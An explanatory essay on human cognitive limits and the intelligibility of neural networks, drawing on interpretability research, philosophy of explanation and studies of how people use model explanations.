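# Human cognitive limits and the intelligibility of neural networks

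## What is left to understand when every weight is known?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure sets the weights by running the program on examples and repeatedly adjusting them. Anyone who has a copy of a network can look up any weight and record every intermediate step of the arithmetic. Even so, nobody can fully explain how a large network writes text, classifies images or predicts the shapes of proteins. This might be because human minds hold only a little at a time, because the networks have no short description, or because of what people demand of an explanation.

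### How a network computes

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights, which companies that publish models usually call parameters. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to another. The activations are the numbers the network produces internally while it processes an input, so they vary with the input.

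*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on networks that process images, gives an example small enough to follow completely. A network receives two numbers and has to return the absolute value of each, using four neurons between input and output. One neuron passes on the first number if it is positive, another passes on the negative of that number if the result is positive, and the other two do the same for the second number. For inputs 3 and −5, the four activations are 3, 0, 0 and 5. Adding the first two and the last two gives the answers, 3 and 5. In its simplest form, this network has sixteen weights, half of them zero. A person can read them in about 15 seconds and then knows what the network will return for any input, and why.

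Fel also trained a version with three neurons in the middle. It has fewer weights to read, but it does the job badly and in a convoluted way, so having fewer weights does not guarantee a clear method.

Neural networks learn their methods through training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes this process for a language model, a network that produces text. The weights start out random. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and no one ever specifies how the model should handle grammar or arithmetic. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher whom the magazine interviewed, compares the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the resulting plant works.

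Researchers sometimes discover a network's method only after training it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which roughly means turning the numbers into waves and combining the waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. They already had access to everything in the network, and no weight had to change before they understood it, so what they gained was something other than access.

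### What researchers look for inside

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Sharkey and colleagues divide the usual procedure into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

Neurons are poor units for understanding a network. A single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing, so no one label fits it. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often spread over many neurons, that represents a property of the input and that the network uses in its computation. Features don't always match the categories a person would expect. In one model trained on images and text together, Fel found that a pattern for dogs' heads was also active for human heads. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry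 out an identifiable piece of its computation, such as finding a relevant word earlier in a sentence.

A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It belongs to a family of methods known as dictionary learning, whose common problem Fel writes as

$$\min_{u,V} \|x - uV\|_p + \lambda\,\Omega(u)$$

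Here $x$ is a set of activations, $V$ is the dictionary, and $u$ records how much of each dictionary entry goes into the mixture. The first term is the error in the rewriting. In the sparse versions, the second term penalizes using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts against accuracy. The dictionary can be very large. Fel's catalogue for one image classifier, which he built with a related method, has more than 10,000 entries, far more than the activations have dimensions.

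The true features of a real network are unknown, so *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures how well sparse dictionary learning recovers features by planting 1,000 known ones in artificial data. With real networks, researchers intervene instead. As Quanta Magazine explains, they can record the activations of certain components on one prompt, insert them while the model processes another, and see whether the answer changes. They have used this method to locate where a model stores certain facts. Yet even when there is strong evidence that a fact is stored in one place, changing another part of the model can sometimes alter its answers about that fact.

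*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that researchers can identify, test and modify at least some internal mechanisms, but that the field is far from a complete science. It leaves open whether techniques that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems will work on the largest models.

### Thirty-three thousand years of reading

In October 2026 the French company Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, a model that it says has 1.05 trillion weights. By October 29 the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone with enough storage can now inspect every one of them.

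Suppose someone tries, at one weight a second, without sleep. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

$$\frac{1.05 \times 10^{12}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 33{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

Someone who read every weight in Mistral Large 4 at one per second and finished today would have started during the last ice age. The model uses only about 49 billion of its weights for any one small piece of text, but reading those would still take some 1,550 years, and the next piece of text may use different ones. The weights would also be unmanageable on paper. According to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), a model of 200 billion weights printed in 14-point type would cover about 46 square miles. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would cover around 240.

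A bigger problem than time is that a reader with endless patience and a perfect memory could finish reading the weights and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. They could reproduce the answer by doing all the multiplications and additions, but the computer running the model already does this, and nobody considers that an explanation. The reader wouldn't know which part of the question mattered, whether the model followed some general procedure, or, without repeating the whole calculation, what a slightly different wording would have done. A person can summarize the sixteen-weight network as "drop the minus sign" and put the numbers aside, but the reader of Mistral Large 4 has no such phrase, nor any assurance that a manageable set of phrases exists.

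Changing a network's format does not make it understandable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that any network could in principle be converted into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements. Though each line would be easy to read, the whole tree would be, in his terms, human-readable but not human-understandable.

The model's developer faces the same gap. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview and the published version, and reports that its score on a test of coding work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%. An engineer with both versions could subtract one set of weights from the other to get an exact list of every change. That list would contain the entire cause of the improvement but would not explain what the model had learned to do differently.

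### To reduce it to the human

Near the end of his thesis, defended in July 2024, Fel turns from methods to the people who use them. He suggests that other forms of intelligence might find the human search for explanations unusual, because they could perhaps decipher a network's weights directly, without the intermediate steps that people need. He doesn't argue that such an intelligence is possible, but he uses the contrast to present explanation as something a particular kind of reader needs rather than a property of the network.

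Fel then applies to machines a line from Albert Camus, "To understand the world is to reduce it to the human". On this view, comprehending a neural network means making it intelligible to us, given what human minds can and cannot do. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, where the line appears, Camus argues that the mind wants to understand the world in human terms but the world does not fit them, and he calls this mismatch the absurd. Fel keeps Camus's description of the task but leaves open whether anyone can complete it.

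The borrowing also introduces an ambiguity, because "reduce" can mean either "translate" or "leave things out". Compressing activations into fewer dimensions, or summarising a model's decision with a simple linear formula, makes the result look human by removing whatever doesn't. Elsewhere in the thesis, Fel worries that these methods may produce more confusion than clarity.

He sees two possibilities. The first, which we can call the hidden-simplicity hypothesis, is that trained networks have a short description that humans could grasp but haven't yet found, such as a symmetry or a simple algorithm. The second is that they are genuinely complex systems, a prospect he calls both more daunting and exciting. On this genuine-complexity hypothesis, no short description captures most of what a trained network does. Much of the field works as though something close to the first were true. *There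 Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a description of their mechanisms that humans can understand. That belief gives researchers a reason to look for such a description, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

Fel also warns of a risk that "lies in not confusing complexity with completeness", though he must mean that the risk lies in confusing them. He doesn't define completeness, but the surrounding sentences suggest what he means. He expects understanding to grow gradually, as people discover simple concepts and assemble them, and he wants the result to capture a network's detailed structures as well as the basic motifs that govern its behaviour. An account could therefore be very intricate and still miss a motif. The warning may also mean that a system too complex for a complete account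 isn't necessarily beyond all understanding.

### Mind, network or standard

Both of Fel's paths are about the network, but whether a network is intelligible also depends on the kind of mind trying to understand it and on the stated standard and purpose of that understanding. When understanding fails, the way to find the source is to change one of these things and hold the others fixed.

The difficulty may lie in the reader's mind rather than in the network. A child who hasn't learned negative numbers, for example, can't follow even the sixteen-weight network. Yampolskiy notes more generally that an explanation's usefulness depends on the person trying to comprehend it. If large models are hard to understand for this reason, a reader with a bigger memory or different concepts would understand the same weights. Differences in concepts, however, involve both the mind and the network. Ayonrinde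 and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, depict human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Any machine concept that people could never grasp would lie outside the overlap, and one could attribute the difficulty equally well to the mind or to the network.

An experiment in Fel's thesis, with 174 people recruited online, provides some direct evidence about the network's role. Some participants saw artificial pictures of what most strongly activates a given output of an image classifier, while a control group saw none. Everyone then looked at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which copy would activate that output more. Each participant did this for three networks. The vision transformer, whose design is related to that of language models, was significantly harder to interpret than the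 other two. Because the participants and the test were the same for all three, the difference came from the network or from how well the pictures suited it.

The experiment also compared two ways of making the pictures. People who saw Fel's new kind did better than people who saw an older kind, and the older kind showed no significant advantage over no pictures. So people can fail to understand a network because the explanation is poor, even if neither they nor the network are to blame. Those who believe networks are simple underneath can explain every failure so far this way, which makes their view hard to refute.

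Whether a network can be understood also depends on what counts as understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Some of these goals require much less understanding than others. In Fel's tests with users, heat maps showing the parts of an image a model relies on were enough to expose a bias in simple cases, but were of little use in complex ones. Someone who only wants to catch such a bias may already understand a large network well enough. No one will ever hold an account of every weight in mind at once, but no one understands a modern operating system in that much detail either.

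It is still unknown whether large trained networks have a description that a person can grasp and that also meets a worthwhile standard. If not, it matters whether the person, the way networks are built, or the standard would have to change.

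## What does it mean to make a network intelligible?

Whether large networks are intelligible depends partly on what counts as intelligible. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several standards, and a model can meet one and fail another. Two small models show this. One is the sixteen-weight network that returns the absolute values of two numbers. The other is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no questions to each case to reach an answer. Suppose a hospital has trained a tree with ten thousand nodes to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die. About half the nodes hold questions, such as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the rest hold risk estimates.

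### Following the calculation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. He separated three meanings. The strictest, simulatability, means that a person can contemplate the whole model at once. As a test, he suggested that someone should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.

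The sixteen-weight network passes. The tree is harder to judge, because nobody can contemplate ten thousand nodes at once, but a nurse could work out the estimate for any one patient in a few minutes. If the tree is well balanced, each question roughly halves the number of estimates still possible, so twelve or thirteen questions are enough to pick one out of 5,000. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested that there might be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

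Researchers still use his scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. This caps both the size of a tree and the work of following it to an answer, but size grows much faster with depth. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 answers, while one thirteen deep can have 8,192.

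Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, despite the reputation of trees and lists of rules for clarity and of networks for obscurity. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules. Each may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision by thought alone. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thought the limits of human cognition kept the room for disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Mistral Large 4 has almost eleven orders of magnitude more weights than the small network, so it fails the standard on any plausible reading of "reasonable".

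His second meaning, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Both models are decomposable, since each question in the tree makes sense to a doctor, and each neuron in the network passes on either a number or its negative. But if the hospital replaced "blood pressure" with "variable 17" to protect privacy, the tree would no longer be decomposable, even though the nurse could follow it as quickly as before.

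*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the standards as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That can't be right under Lipton's definitions, because a person can easily simulate a decision tree with five questions about unnamed variables even though none of its parts means anything to them.

Readable parts can also mislead. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In Lipton's example, such a model relates flu to vaccination, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor reading a question deep in the hospital's decision tree faces a similar problem, because the question applies only to patients whose earlier answers led there.

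Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's remaining standard, concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks. Even tiny networks can go wrong, as Fel's three-neuron network did when it learned a bad and convoluted method. Whether the hospital's tree meets the standard depends on how the hospital trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes a method that produces provably minimal trees, but not every method does. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the same term differently, to mean understanding how a finished model arrives at its output, and both of our models are transparent in that sense.

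Lipton observed that people have none of these forms of transparency. Patients accept a doctor's reasons without access to the calculations in the doctor's brain. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is also no set protocol for measuring whether a person can simulate a model, and uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

### Seeing what follows without doing the sums

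Oddly, someone who multiplies and adds correctly but notices no pattern still passes the test of simulatability, even though they have no more insight into the network than the computer that runs it.

*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes the philosopher Henk de Regt's standard for scientific theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without performing exact calculations. The idea goes back to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. De Regt and his co-author Dieks wouldn't count an oracle as a scientific theory even if it predicted every observation perfectly, because nobody could grasp how it arrived at its predictions.

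The small network meets this standard, because anyone who understands it can see that 7 and −7 will give the same result and that doubling an input will double the output. The hospital's tree probably doesn't, because the nurse can get an estimate for every patient on the ward and still not know, without going through the questions again, whether the tree generally gives older patients a higher risk or how lower blood pressure would affect a particular estimate.

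De Regt holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on the abilities and background knowledge of the scientists who use it. By this account, a decision tree might be intelligible to a doctor who has developed a feel for it over years of use, but not to a newcomer.

Another philosopher, Wilkenfeld, connects understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise his view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that condenses their observations and lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Nobody can understand purely random observations in this sense, because they contain no regularities to compress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone isn't enough for understanding, since zipping a file makes it shorter but no clearer.

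"Drop the minus sign" compresses the small network very well. The number of nodes in a tree doesn't determine how well it can be compressed. Someone could train a second tree, also with ten thousand nodes, to return the absolute value of a number between −100 and 100. It would cut that range into about 5,000 slightly uneven strips, each around 0.04 wide, and store an answer for each. The same four words would predict its output to within a few hundredths. The hospital's tree is the same size and just as readable node by node, but it may have no summary nearly as short.

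### Right answers by the wrong steps

"Drop the minus sign" is a good guide to what the second tree returns, but it doesn't describe how the tree works. The tree finds the right strip and looks up a stored answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have terms for this difference. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, its steps must also match the model's internal mechanisms. More exactly, an explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$, over some range of data $D$, to the extent that

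$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{at each layer } i,$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ stands for the intermediate values that $E$ gives for an input from $D$, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the model's actual activations on that input.

We can try this on the small network, whose activations are 3 and 0 for the input 3, and 0 and 5 for the input −5. One explanation is that the first neuron passes on the input and the second passes on its negative, each only when the result is positive. This predicts the activations correctly. A rival explanation is that the network squares the input and then takes the positive square root. The rival gives the correct output for every possible input, so testing outputs could never rule it out. But it predicts intermediate values of 9 and 25, which appear nowhere in the network.

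Getting the steps right also helps predict what happens with unfamiliar inputs. If the second tree is given the number 1,000, far outside its training range, it will put 1,000 in the top strip and return roughly 100. Someone who knows about the strips will predict this mistake, while someone who thinks the tree drops minus signs will expect 1,000.

Still, an explanation can be faithful without making a network intelligible. A complete list of Mistral Large 4's weights, with instructions for using them, is completely faithful but doesn't help a reader understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that match the network, compress what they explain, and can be understood by people. These aims often conflict. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of how researchers measure explanations, note that accurately capturing a model's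 decision process tends to make an explanation harder to understand.

### How precise, and for whom?

How to settle that conflict depends on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant wants to know what to change so that the next application succeeds. A short list is best, and every item on it has to work, because the applicant will act on it. The scientist can tolerate some false leads, which other knowledge will rule out, but doesn't want to miss a real discovery and is willing to read a longer explanation. A hospital deciding whether to rely on an early warning system for cardiac arrest needs a different explanation from either of these.

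Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob on networks in general: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The second tree is an example. If an error of a tenth is acceptable, the rule "drop the minus sign" fully describes its outputs between −100 and 100. If no error is acceptable, you need the positions of some 5,000 strips and the answer stored for each. People who disagree about whether that tree is simple may only differ in how much error they accept.

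Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following a suggestion from the researcher Nora Belrose, add that people must choose how to measure precision. Suppose that 99 of every 100 numbers fed into the small network are positive. The explanation "It returns the number unchanged" is then right 99% of the time, so its average score would be excellent, even though it is wrong about every negative number, the only case where the network does anything interesting. That average might be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of the network's behaviour, but not for someone who has to guarantee it.

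Although explanations depend on what people want, there is still a fact about what the network does. People choose the question, but once they have fixed the inputs, the tolerance and the measure, whether an explanation passes depends on the network. The square-root story is an incorrect account of the small network's steps for any purpose, because the network never computes 9 or 25. The loan applicant and the scientist can have different explanations of one model, and both can be true, though either could also be false.

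Under this reply, no single explanation is the correct one, since several can pass at different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network does have one ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", in terms of the structures it has learned. They may be right, but that explanation could be far too long for anyone to read.

The tools also rest on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. The method will produce a dictionary of features whether or not this is true of the network. That is a reason to check the results against the network's behaviour and activations, but it doesn't mean that all interpretations are equally good.

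### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Scientists increasingly use neural networks as models of other things, such as the brain, and the standards of intelligibility lead to a dispute about these models. Chirimuuta argues that in neuroscience, the models that predict best give scientists less understanding.

One of her cases is decoding movement from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls it. For nearly three decades researchers used a simple method from 1986, the population vector algorithm. It assumes that a typical neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve, peaking when the intended movement is in that neuron's preferred direction, and that preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe that both assumptions are false, but the method worked surprisingly well and is easy to reason about. If one neuron fires more, it is clear without any calculation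 that the estimated movement swings towards that neuron's preferred direction. Newer decoders based on neural networks predict much better but are harder to picture.

Chirimuuta also concludes that if a false model can give this much understanding, then understanding can't just be knowing true facts about nature. She thinks it often comes from idealisations, which leave out or distort part of the truth.

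In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reject the trade-off. They separate two reasons why a network is hard to understand: training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation researchers later find may be complicated. Better methods might solve the first problem. They quote Chirimuuta's published argument that the second alone is enough to make a network hard to understand. Even if scientists wrote out a trained network's equations by hand, she argues, the equations would be nonlinear and have many more terms than the older models.

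Crook and Kästner concede that such a model is harder to understand. They deny that scientists therefore understand less about the brain. To show the difference they imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two numbers, and he understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model covers all five factors. In her head she estimates

$$0.8x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4,$$

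sometimes mixing up the multipliers and always leaving out the fifth factor. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner credit her with the better understanding of the system, despite her shaky grasp of the model.

I'm not sure

 that this follows, a defender of the trade-off might reply. Alice's model is small enough for a rough sum in the head, while Chirimuuta is worried about models with far too many terms for that. The example also measures understanding by the accuracy of predictions, which is exactly what Chirimuuta wants to keep apart from it. Crook and Kästner themselves say that whether complex models deepen understanding in practice is an empirical question.

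They have better evidence in a 2022 study of working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues, who trained networks to remember items over a delay. Some of the networks had a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections, and others didn't. Both kinds could still remember the items despite distractions, but those with the mechanism held up better when they lost connections, and their activity was closer to that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. Because the researchers had chosen how the two kinds of network differed, they could learn something about how brains might store memories without working out what each weight does. Chirimuuta may well be right about individual models, but scientists can learn from a model without surveying its equations.

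### Understanding the world through a network

The dispute depends on the difference between understanding a network and using it to understand something else. A person can succeed at one and fail at the other. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Someone who notices this has understood that part of the model correctly. The pattern in the records was real, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. The patients with asthma survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have taken that treatment away.

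Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* looks at the opposite case, in which a network predicts the world well but its users know little about how it does so. One group trained 32 networks to make weather forecasts using almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, and their combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. If the networks correctly predict a storm, do the scientists then understand why it happened?

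On Beisbart's account, a trained network usually doesn't enable people to understand why something happened. For that, they need an explanation that is correct in the relevant respects, and they must accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to draw inferences from it. A conventional weather simulation contains the laws of fluid motion because its programmers put them there. A trained network might contain such laws or might rely on correlations alone, and its users typically can't tell which.

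Lemos and colleagues extracted Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the planets, but this is only an apparent counterexample, because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers could recognise the explanation inside the network because they already had most of it.

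Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn something from opaque models. In one study he discusses, researchers ran a machine-learning model of the Earth's temperature with and without the human contribution to warming, and it reproduced the observed rise only when they included that contribution. If the model represents the climate accurately, this result supports the claim that people have caused at least part of the warming, and the researchers didn't need to examine the model's internal workings to get it. Using a network to explain a particular event requires more, including some knowledge of which variables the network uses. Beisbart adds that even a scientist who knew what explanation a network contained probably couldn't reason with it, because an explanation with so many parameters would be too complicated.

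## Which human limits constrain an explanation?

Beisbart's imagined scientist, who knows what explanation a network contains but can't reason with it, has run into a human limit. Fel's view that comprehending a network means making it intelligible to us rests on limits of this kind. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An explanation succeeds only if the person who receives it comes to understand.
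2. People can hold and follow only a little at once.
3. A full account of a large network contains far more than that.
4. Therefore, any explanation of a large network that people can use must select some of what the network does and omit the rest.

Some people reject premise 1 because they think an account can explain a network even if no one can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation, for example, might be far too long for anyone to read. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", because people who call such an account an explanation still need a shorter one they can use.

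Few people deny premise 2 outright, but a common reply is that the limit restricts the number of items, not how much each one stands for. Supporters of the hidden-simplicity hypothesis deny premise 3 because they expect a full account of a network's method to be short. *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, 2023) instead challenges the demand for explanations. It agrees that large networks are very hard to explain, but points out that human intelligence is opaque too and asks what justifies expecting more of machines.

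A limit on memory is not enough to show that people can't follow a complete account of a neural network. A mathematician can check every line of a long proof without ever holding the whole proof in mind. In the same way, people can follow a complete account that is too big to hold in mind at once, as long as they have time to get through it.

### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a knower $X$ at a time $t$ if $X$ does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time (roughly, the ones that matter for knowing how the process reaches its result). The process is essentially opaque to $X$ if $X$'s nature makes it impossible to know them all.

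On this definition, the sixteen-weight network is opaque to someone who hasn't looked at it, and stops being opaque after they read it for about 15 seconds. If every weight in Mistral Large 4 is relevant, that model is essentially opaque to humans, because no one lives the 33,000 years it would take to read them all. It might not be opaque to a different kind of knower.

But individual weights may be the wrong level of detail for an explanation. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares networks with fluids. Physicists can model much of how a fluid flows with equations that ignore its particles. Sarkar also cautions that knowing how each part behaves doesn't guarantee that anyone can foresee what the whole will do. Physicists know the law that governs three bodies pulling on one another, but they have no general formula for the paths and must approximate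 them numerically.

### Memory, time, concepts and causes

Working memory holds information while a person is using it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven items. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan put the figure at about four, focusing on experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

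People can write an explanation down instead of holding it all in memory, but reading it still takes time. Sarkar calculates that one person would need 40 years to check the labels in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. That assumes 30 seconds per image, eight hours a day. For years the collection contained racist and homophobic labels for photographs of real people, and thousands of researchers built models on it before anyone examined those labels closely.

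A reader also needs the right concepts. For example, a child who hasn't learned negative numbers can't follow the sixteen-weight network. People can learn many of the concepts they lack, but a network might use some that no person could grasp.

People want particular causes. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to one another. In Sarkar's summary, people ask why one thing happened rather than another and pick a few causes from a possibly infinite number. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

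Sarkar gives the example of a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's share of dessert. "Because I am hungry" may be true, but she wants to know why he didn't leave it for his brother. "Because he stole a sausage from me first" answers that question. A better memory wouldn't change her question, and the boy's hunger isn't part of the answer she wants. Some of the omission in step 4 is therefore part of giving a good explanation.

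### How much fits in a chunk

George Miller's limit applies to chunks, and a chunk can stand for any amount of detail. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who sees nine separate letters will struggle to remember them, but someone who recognizes the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA has only three items to remember.

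Learning can make chunks much larger. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of random digits. Over about 230 hours, he went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became a near-record mile of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds.

The main reply to the argument from working memory is that people can group many details into one chunk. A researcher who has studied a circuit for months can treat it as one item and think about how it interacts with others. Four such chunks might cover a large part of a network, and a reader could examine the details of any one of them when a question required it.

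The student's case also shows the limits of chunking. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, he could remember only about six, so his training had not enlarged his working memory in general. It also didn't help him understand the digits, which were random and had no meaning. Chunks can help people understand a network only if they correspond to how the network works.

A chunk with the wrong label also hides errors. Fel's pattern for dogs' heads, for example, was also active for human heads. Someone who thinks of it as "dog's head" has a convenient unit but will make bad predictions about photographs of people.

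### What a new idea costs

Lage and colleagues measured how different kinds of complexity in an explanation affect the people who use it. They wrote sets of rules by hand, in a style that machine-learning systems can produce, and told participants that the rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

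The researchers recruited 900 people online, but only about 370 passed the practice questions and were included in the analysis. Six experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often a condition appeared. The table gives the average effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Addition to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---:|---:|
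| One new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. The two kinds of length had a significant effect in only one setting, and repetition had a significant effect in neither. People spent over 20 seconds longer on an explanation with five new concepts than on an explanation with one.

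Participants were 8 seconds faster with recipes, and 13 seconds faster with medicines, when the rules spelled out a new concept each time instead of defining it once and then using its name. The researchers had expected names to help.

Lage and colleagues call the new concepts "cognitive chunks", but they were unfamiliar to participants, who had to look up what each name meant. A name becomes a chunk in George Miller's sense once a person can use it without looking it up. The experiment measured the effort that new concepts require and gave participants little chance to benefit from them, so the result is probably not evidence against chunking.

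More complex rules did not make people significantly less accurate. Lage and colleagues think the effects showed up as delay because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which accuracy did fall. The more operations it took to run a model, the worse participants did, both at working out its prediction and at saying how a small change in the input would affect it.

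Questions about changes were also the hardest for Lage's participants, who answered them less accurately, and generally more slowly, than they made straightforward predictions. Answering such questions takes the ability de Regt requires for intelligibility, which is to see what follows without running the whole calculation.

Researchers often want to score explanations without recruiting anyone. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, propose a measure for explanations that divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. If input $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the credit, the complexity of the explanation is

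$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The score is 0 for an explanation that gives all the credit to one input, 0.69 for one that splits it equally between two, and 2.08 for one that splits it equally among eight. Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness separately.

The formula measures how widely an explanation spreads credit among variables, but it doesn't account for what the reader knows. Replacing "blood pressure" with "variable 17" leaves the score unchanged. Judging by Lage's results, unfamiliar ideas may well burden the reader more than widely spread credit does.

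### Clear models and missed mistakes

Some people cannot safely use even a model with two inputs, so memory is not the only problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the prediction. In the two-fact version that showed these amounts, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000.

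The researchers arranged for both versions to give the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented. People who saw the clear two-fact version did best in the two experiments that asked them to guess the model's prediction, so that version was the most interpretable of the four by the test of simulatability.

Seeing a clear, simple model didn't help people make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better, on average, to accept the model's estimate, but seeing how it worked did not make them follow it more closely. The model's price for an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

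The exception was an experiment in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had overloaded people, who then missed the unusual combination.

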